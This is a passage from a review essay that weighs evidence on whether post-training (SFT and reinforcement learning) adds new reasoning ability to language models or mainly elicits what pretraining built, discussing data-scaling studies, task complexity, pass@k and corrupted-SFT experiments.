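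The gap is wider on multihop questions (0.99 against 0.83), but that test had only 100 questions, so each score has a margin of error of about 9 points. The fitted curve predicts 28% accuracy at 1,000 examples and 32% at the full 2,700, but the model in the table above scored 36% with 1,000.

Raghavendra and colleagues write that models improve their reasoning "or learn to apply it effectively", and the falling error counts could result from either.

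The training and test problems also came from the same source, so a model might improve by getting used to GSM8K's style. It might also have seen the test problems in pretraining. To check for leaks, the team used GSM1k, 1,205 new problems that Scale AI had commissioned, and found a similar upward trend. Leaked answers are therefore unlikely to explain the gains, but familiarity with the style still could, because GSM1k closely imitates GSM8K. When Zhang and colleagues asked people to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five, people chose correctly 22% of the time, barely better than guessing.

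### Larger datasets and harder problems

Other studies support the general pattern well. In *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data*, Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA models on fractions of three datasets, from 1/256 of each to the whole. Maths scores kept rising with more data, while general chat ability appeared with about 1,000 examples and improved only slowly after that. So LIMA could be right about chat even though the same number of examples fell well short on maths.

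*EvoLM* (Qi, Nie et al., 2025) noted that the proposed power law rested on at most 10,000 examples, and fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model, pretrained for the study, on 50,000 to 400,000. Maths scores rose throughout, with diminishing returns, while scores on other kinds of reasoning, such as code and logic, fluctuated and sometimes fell. The model solved only about 13% of maths problems after 100,000 examples, so a stronger one might behave differently. But *MathScale* (2024) found that the scores of LLaMA-2 7B grew nearly logarithmically up to two million maths examples. For agents that fix software, *SWE-Master* (2026) reports that scores rose from 6.2% to 57.8% over 60,000 examples, with little improvement after 48,000. Maths and software scores may well saturate eventually, but in these studies they kept rising far beyond 1,000 examples.

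Performance doesn't always rise smoothly or across all tasks. *PhysFieldBench* (2026), a test of whether models that handle images can interpret physical fields, found that scores jumped from 4.1 to 45.9 between 900 and 2,250 examples. Doubling the data again raised scores on the tasks in the training set from 52.6 to 58.2 but cut scores on other tasks from 25.8 to 16.2. Poor data can also cancel the benefit of more examples. In *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025), doubling a varied but mixed-quality set of reasoning examples lowered maths accuracy by 4.9%.

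The main evidence that a small number of examples is enough comes from LIMO, a model that did well on the AIME24 maths contest after Ye and colleagues trained it on 817 examples. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) surveys this literature and finds that fewer than 1,000 well-chosen examples are often enough to improve or elicit reasoning. Reaching the best achievable score may still take more.

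Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested the difference in *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which they also list as LIMO's starting point, on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. The table shows average accuracy on AIME24 over eight attempts per problem, with more attempts at 1,000 training examples.

| Training examples | Medium problems | Hard problems | All 30 problems |
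|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.8% | 0.0% | 8.3% |
| 500 | 82.5% | 11.5% | 45.0% |
| 1,000 | 93.4% | 28.4% | 55.7% |
| 5,000 | 91.3% | 47.9% | 62.9% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 52.1% | 66.7% |
| 20,000 | 93.8% | 49.0% | 63.8% |

A thousand examples were enough for the medium problems but not for the hard ones. A public model trained by others from the same base model on about a million examples solved 64.6% of the hard problems, and Sun and colleagues estimated the ceiling at about 65%. When they tested LIMO, it scored 53.8% overall, no better than their model trained on 1,000 randomly chosen solutions. LIMO's performance is real but can be exceeded, and careful selection of its examples seems to have added little.

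The test has only 30 problems, and the team defined "medium" problems as those that models fine-tuned on small datasets mostly solve, so the finding about them partly follows from that definition. More importantly for the hypothesis, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had already been through post-training, so neither LIMO nor this experiment can show how little data a base model needs.

*Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared fine-tuning sets of about 1,000, 102,000 and 889,000 examples. The larger sets led to higher maths scores, even after subsequent reinforcement learning.

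### Learning new facts

Raghavendra and colleagues built Facts100 to test whether a model can learn facts after pretraining. It covers 100 news events from after March 2023, the knowledge cutoff of Llama-3-8B. Each event has a direct question (which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify?) and a multihop question (who is that artist's father?). They compared the base model with a copy they had already trained on multihop reasoning, using data with no information from after the cutoff. They then gave each model the new facts, either by fine-tuning it on the events and direct questions or by putting the facts in its prompt. The table shows the number of correct answers out of 100.

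| Source of the new facts | Direct: base | Direct: reasoning-tuned | Multihop: base | Multihop: reasoning-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 32 | 12 | 27 |
| Fine-tuning | 65 | 81 | 37 | 55 |
| Prompt | 49 | 86 | 34 | 71 |

Fine-tuning taught both models new facts. The direct scores overstate how much they learned, because the models had trained on those same questions, but scores on the multihop questions, which were new to them, also rose by 25 points or more. So a model's knowledge doesn't come entirely from pretraining. LIMA claims only that it comes "almost entirely" from pretraining, though, and a hundred news events are far too few to contradict that.

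Raghavendra and colleagues also conclude that training a model to reason makes it better at absorbing new knowledge. Their figures don't support this for fine-tuning. The reasoning-tuned model gained 28 points on multihop questions and the base model gained 25, a difference well within the noise. On direct questions the base model gained more (57 points against 49). The tuned model finished ahead mainly because it started ahead, by 32 to 8 on direct questions, before it was trained on any new facts. Since its earlier training contained no news from after the cutoff, that lead suggests the training helped it use what it already knew (elicitation).

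The tuned model did benefit more from having the facts in its prompt, gaining 44 points on multihop questions while the base model gained 22. This is a useful improvement in handling the supplied facts, but it doesn't involve storing them. Training in answering questions explains part of the improvement. With the facts in the prompt, a base model tuned on LIMA's data got 48 multihop questions right, compared with 34 for the untuned model.

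Learning new facts this way can also have a cost. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, sorted factual questions by whether Google's PaLM 2-S base model ever answered them correctly over many attempts. They then fine-tuned it on sets of fixed size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it did learn them, it gave more wrong answers to other questions, including many that it had previously answered correctly. They summarised the relationship as

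accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

where K and U are the shares of the whole training set made up of known and unknown examples that the model has learned. If half the set is unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score about 41% on the test, and one that has learned everything about 36%.

Training on only unknown facts did the most damage. At its best point in training, the model still correctly answered 95.6% of the questions that the base model had reliably got right. After 50 passes, when it had memorised the whole training set, it correctly answered 55.8%. Gekhman and colleagues see their results as support for the view that models get most of their factual knowledge from pretraining and that fine-tuning teaches them to use it more efficiently.

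The two studies are compatible. Raghavendra and colleagues also found that false details about the events caused many of the wrong multihop answers, though less often in the reasoning-tuned model. But Facts100 doesn't test older knowledge, so it would largely miss the damage that Gekhman and colleagues measured. Gekhman and colleagues could avoid most of that damage by stopping training after five to ten passes, but by then the model had learned only a small fraction of the new facts.

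## Whether later training adds ability or makes it easier to reach

Many of the results so far could mean either that fine-tuning taught a model something new or that it helped the model use what it already had. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, by Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, replies to the critics without choosing between these explanations. It measures how much information someone has to add to a pretrained model to reach a given score.

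### Task complexity

Task complexity is the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task. A program that solved 90% of GSM8K without a language model would presumably be very long, because it would have to contain everything needed to read English and plan the steps. A program that can call on a pretrained model may be far shorter. The complexity of a task given a model is

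C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P on T, with access to θ, ≥ δ }

where T is the task, δ is the target score, θ is the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and P is any program. Leaving out θ gives the complexity without a model. In these terms, the hypothesis is that many useful tasks are complex without a pretrained model but need only a short program with one.

Three familiar ways of adapting a model all count as programs:

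- **A prompt:** the program stores a few worked examples and puts them in front of each question.
- **A small dataset:** the program stores training examples, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers with the tuned model.
- **Added weights:** the program stores a small set of extra weights and attaches them to the model.

The length is the size of the Python script plus whatever it stores. Standard software libraries don't count, and the model compresses the stored text, so text it predicts well adds very little. The work of finding the program doesn't count either. Even if someone trains the added weights on hundreds of thousands of examples, only the finished weights add to the length. Task complexity is therefore a poor guide to how much work post-training takes.

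### How short the programs are

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested three open models that had completed only the first stage of training. With no examples in the prompt, all three scored below 30% on GSM8K. BLEU, in the table, measures how much a translation overlaps with a human one.

| Model | Task | Score reached | Program length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B | GSM8K | 72.2% | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) |
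| Olmo3-32B | GSM8K | 78.4% | about 151 kilobytes |
| Olmo3-7B | English to French | 34.4 BLEU (from 22.6) | 3,992 bits (499 bytes) |
| Olmo3-7B | GSM8K | 67.6% | about 625 kilobytes |
| SmolLM3 (3B) | GSM8K | 58.4% | about 6.2 gigabytes |

The shortest programs were mostly prompts, and the script for a prompt takes up 3,704 bits by itself. If the program in the first row was a prompt, only about 80 bytes of compressed examples made the difference between a score below 30% and one above 70%. That is probably too little data to teach the model arithmetic.

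The last row probably isn't a serious problem for the hypothesis. Its 6.2-gigabyte program is about the size of SmolLM3 itself at 16 bits per weight, so it is presumably a complete fine-tuned copy of the model. The compressed GSM8K training data take up less than 4 megabytes. A program that stored the data and repeated the training should reach the same score, so the true complexity is probably more than a thousand times smaller.

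The team also compared pretrained and post-trained versions of the two smaller models. After post-training, making programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes barely improved the scores. The researchers conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and that post-training greatly reduces the information needed to reach it.

That leaves part of the change unexplained, because SmolLM3's best GSM8K score also rose from 58.4% to 82.8%. No program the team tried on the pretrained model came close to the post-trained model's score. The cause is unclear. The team acknowledges that post-training for both models included GSM8K training material, and SmolLM3 also had 3.2 trillion more tokens of intermediate training between the two versions.

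### What the new definition gives up

Raghavendra and colleagues objected that scores keep rising with more fine-tuning data. Vergara-Browne and colleagues accept this. Their definition includes a target score, and they allow that very high scores may need arbitrarily large amounts of information. In effect, they defend the claim that a little information is enough for good performance, while conceding that top performance takes more than a few examples.

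They don't say how short or how good, because they see no principled threshold, so they report the whole trade-off between length and score. This is reasonable as measurement, but it makes the restated hypothesis hard to refute. Critics can cite the megabytes needed for the best scores, while defenders cite the 545 bytes from the same curve.

The measured lengths are also only upper bounds, since nobody can prove that a shorter program doesn't exist. This uncertainty favours the hypothesis, because a short program is good evidence that a task is easy to reach, while a long one may only mean that the search was poor. The team couldn't measure how complex the tasks are without a model, so the claim that they are complex without one is plausible but untested, though for grade-school maths in plain English it is very plausible.

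A bigger concern is that the definition replaces a claim about style with one about information. The 100 news events that Raghavendra and colleagues taught their models would probably fit in a few kilobytes. Answering questions about them in English would take a long program without a pretrained model, but only a short one, containing those few kilobytes, with it. Under the restated hypothesis, this would count as a success, even though the facts weren't in the pretraining data. A short program shows that pretraining supplied most of the information, but the small remainder can still be new knowledge or a new method.

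### Prompts and output layers

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023), an influential early paper on prompting as a substitute for tuning, found that tuning often changes a model's choice of stylistic words. It also found that URIAL, a prompting method that uses a few well-styled examples, could make a base model behave much like a tuned one.

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, took this further by giving base models examples plus rough hints about what an answer should contain. The resulting answers were as similar to tuned models' answers as those were to one another. Lake et al. also found that tuned models give less varied answers largely because tuning removes unhelpful material and combines information from several possible answers into one. This is good evidence that chat tuning adds little content of its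 own. But the hints supply some of the content, and they presumably have to change with each question, so they aren't a single short program. Similarity to a tuned model's answer is also a weaker test than correctness.

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, defined "superficial" by where in the model a change occurs. They retrained only the final layer of the Llama 2 base model, which turns the model's internal state into a choice of next token, to imitate Llama 2-Chat. The retrained layer can change which words the model prefers, but not how it combines information from earlier in the text. Each cell gives the results for the 7B and then the 13B model.

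| Version of Llama 2 | GSM8K | Truthful, informative answers | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.7% / 6.6% | 34% / 23% | 66% / 80% |
| Base with URIAL prompt | 4.9% / 17.7% | 41% / 50% | 7% / 5% |
| Tuned on LIMA's data | 5.8% / 11.4% | 42% / 51% | 84% / 82% |
| Final layer retrained | 14.0% / 22.6% | 66% / 55% | 0% / 0% |
| Llama 2-Chat | 23.0% / 32.4% | 68% / 71% | 0% / 0% |

On this safety test, the new final layer reproduced all of Llama 2-Chat's gain, but in maths it recovered a little over half. In one example, the model with the new layer laid out its steps as neatly as Llama 2-Chat but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894 instead of $694. Chen and colleagues conclude that safety training is largely superficial but that reasoning requires deeper changes. The LIMA row also suggests that training on 1,000 pleasant examples is not enough to make a model safe.

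Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that retraining the final layer is a poor way to find short programs. On Olmo3-7B, it produced longer programs and lower maths scores than their other methods. They also see no reason to call only changes to the final layer superficial.

In Ivison and colleagues' tests, the Llama 2 13B base model scored 25.0% on GSM8K with only worked examples in the prompt, higher than the version with the retrained layer. A better prompt would therefore have brought out part of what looks like deeper knowledge in the table.

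Still, the two teams answered different questions. LIMA's original claim was about format, and a layer that can only change word choice tests that claim fairly directly. *Represented but misread* (2026), which intervenes on models' internal states at different stages of training, also finds the hypothesis only partly right. It holds for how the models represent a text, but in some models post-training reduced the information available at the point where the model answers.

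### Reinforcement learning and pass@k

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a more likely source of new ability than chat tuning. The model attempts problems with checkable answers, without example solutions to imitate, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The reward depends on whether the answer is correct, whereas Llama 2-Chat's reward was based on human preferences.

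Researchers often test whether such training adds ability by measuring pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of two problems. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
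| Before training | 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
| After training | 45% | 50% | 50% |

The trained model is much more useful if you only get one attempt, but it can solve fewer problems.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that trained models beat their base models in maths, coding and visual reasoning when given few attempts per problem, but the base models overtook them as attempts reached the tens or hundreds. On one maths benchmark, a 32B base model led its trained version by about 9 points with 128 attempts per problem. The base models could solve nearly every problem that their trained versions could. The researchers concluded that current methods mostly make existing solutions more likely.

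One objection is that a model given hundreds of attempts may guess the right number. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt only if its reasoning is also correct, and reports that reinforcement learning then helps at every k. But Yue and colleagues had checked some of the reasoning by hand, and found at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of 25 very hard GSM8K problems that the base model solved. Guessing also can't easily explain the coding results, because an answer has to pass a set of tests.

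Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why ordinary training might get stuck. A common method, GRPO, samples a group of attempts at each problem and gives each one an advantage of

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

with a tiny constant added to the denominator to prevent division by zero. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The problems that most need a new idea provide no signal.

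Cai and colleagues tried to fix this by fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions to about 20 hard problems before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Yue and colleagues likewise found that a model fine-tuned on a stronger model's solutions beat its base at every k they tested. So supervised fine-tuning may be one of the better ways to add ability. The gain Cai and colleagues found looks like new ability when measured by pass@k, but a few dozen solutions contain very little information, so the teacher's contribution could still count as superficial when measured by task complexity.

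### Small changes with large effects

Two studies from autumn 2026 looked at what reinforcement learning changes. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, let a 4B base model write most of each answer but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' top choices differed. These substitutions made up about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain on 120 competition problems. Making the base model begin with "Alright" recovered 35%. The gain doesn't seem to be only a matter of style, however, because the later substitutions contributed more than the opening, and inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules didn't reproduce their effect.

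Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found that short training mostly strengthened internal features linked to formatting, such as step breaks and answer markers. One model got 29 GSM8K problems right only after training, but the untrained version solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Longer training seems to improve more than formatting, because when they trained a model for another 2,000 steps, its accuracy with formatting ignored rose from 30.0% to 40.8%.

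### Evidence for new abilities

Liu, Diao and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning lets models solve problems that their base models fail even after many attempts. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models, including a later version of ProRL, with their starting models on physics and maths. Most of the gains came from the trained models finishing within the length limit or answering correctly more often. Problems that the trained model solved and the starting model failed in all eight attempts, minus the reverse cases, added at most 2.1 points on any test set. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model solved, about five held up under closer checking.

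That is strong evidence about these 20 models, but all of them started from models that already wrote long chains of reasoning. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model expands the set of GSM8K problems it can solve, while the same training after supervised fine-tuning mostly makes the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

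The best evidence that later training adds ability comes from Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They pretrained a small model on an artificial language of rewriting rules, so they knew exactly what it had seen. They gave it problems whose step-by-step solutions were too long for its output limit, so it could solve them only by finding shortcuts. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts, using valid shortcuts that combined several rules.

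They repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, a real language model, on simplifying logic circuits. Before reinforcement learning, it rarely solved circuits that needed shortcuts, even with 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, with 16 attempts, it solved 27 of 40 circuits at the easiest difficulty level that needed shortcuts and 4 of 40 at the hardest. It also correctly applied one shortcut that the training had never demonstrated or required, on 7 of 9 circuits.

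Yang would attribute some gains of this kind to finishing within the output limit, since a model with more room might solve the same problems by a longer method. But the shortcuts were new, and the researchers could check every step. Abdulsalam and colleagues describe pretraining as supplying the ingredients from which reinforcement learning builds procedures. This contradicts a strict claim that post-training adds no new ability, though pretraining still gets most of the credit.

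Other recent results suggest when to expect such gains. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) finds that a model can learn to combine skills through reinforcement learning if it has already learned each one. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) finds that hard problems and extended training do most to broaden what a model can solve. In *AuXSpec* (2026), a 27B model learned to write formal specifications for programs. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 85.7% of problems before reinforcement learning and 96.3% after, gaining 33 problems and losing one. Yue and colleagues' pattern is therefore common but not universal.

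### Form from SFT, reasoning from reinforcement learning

In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (November 2026), Misra, Vinod and Dai separated the two stages of post-training in OLMo-2-1B. They fine-tuned the base model on GSM8K solutions, up to 100% of which they had deliberately corrupted, and then applied reinforcement learning. The scores below are pass@2.

| SFT data | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
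|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.0% |
| Correct GSM8K solutions | 43.6% | 60.7% |
| Fully corrupted GSM8K solutions (average) | 13.8% | about 60% |
| Eight three-line examples with wrong sums | – | 69.3% |

Eight examples with wrong answers prepared the model for reinforcement learning better than thousands of correct solutions did. Because their answers were wrong, the examples can't have taught the model to add, so they must have helped by showing it how to lay out an answer. Misra and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning teaches form and that reinforcement learning then discovers the reasoning.

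The first half of that conclusion is convincing, at least for a small model on one benchmark, but the second half is less certain. The scorer accepted only answers in an exact format, so some of the gap between 35.0% and 69.3% may come from rejected answers that were correct. Given 32 attempts, the model that had skipped SFT reached 80.1%, less than 10 points behind the other versions. Reinforcement learning clearly made correct reasoning more reliable, but the study doesn't establish that the base model couldn't already reason correctly.
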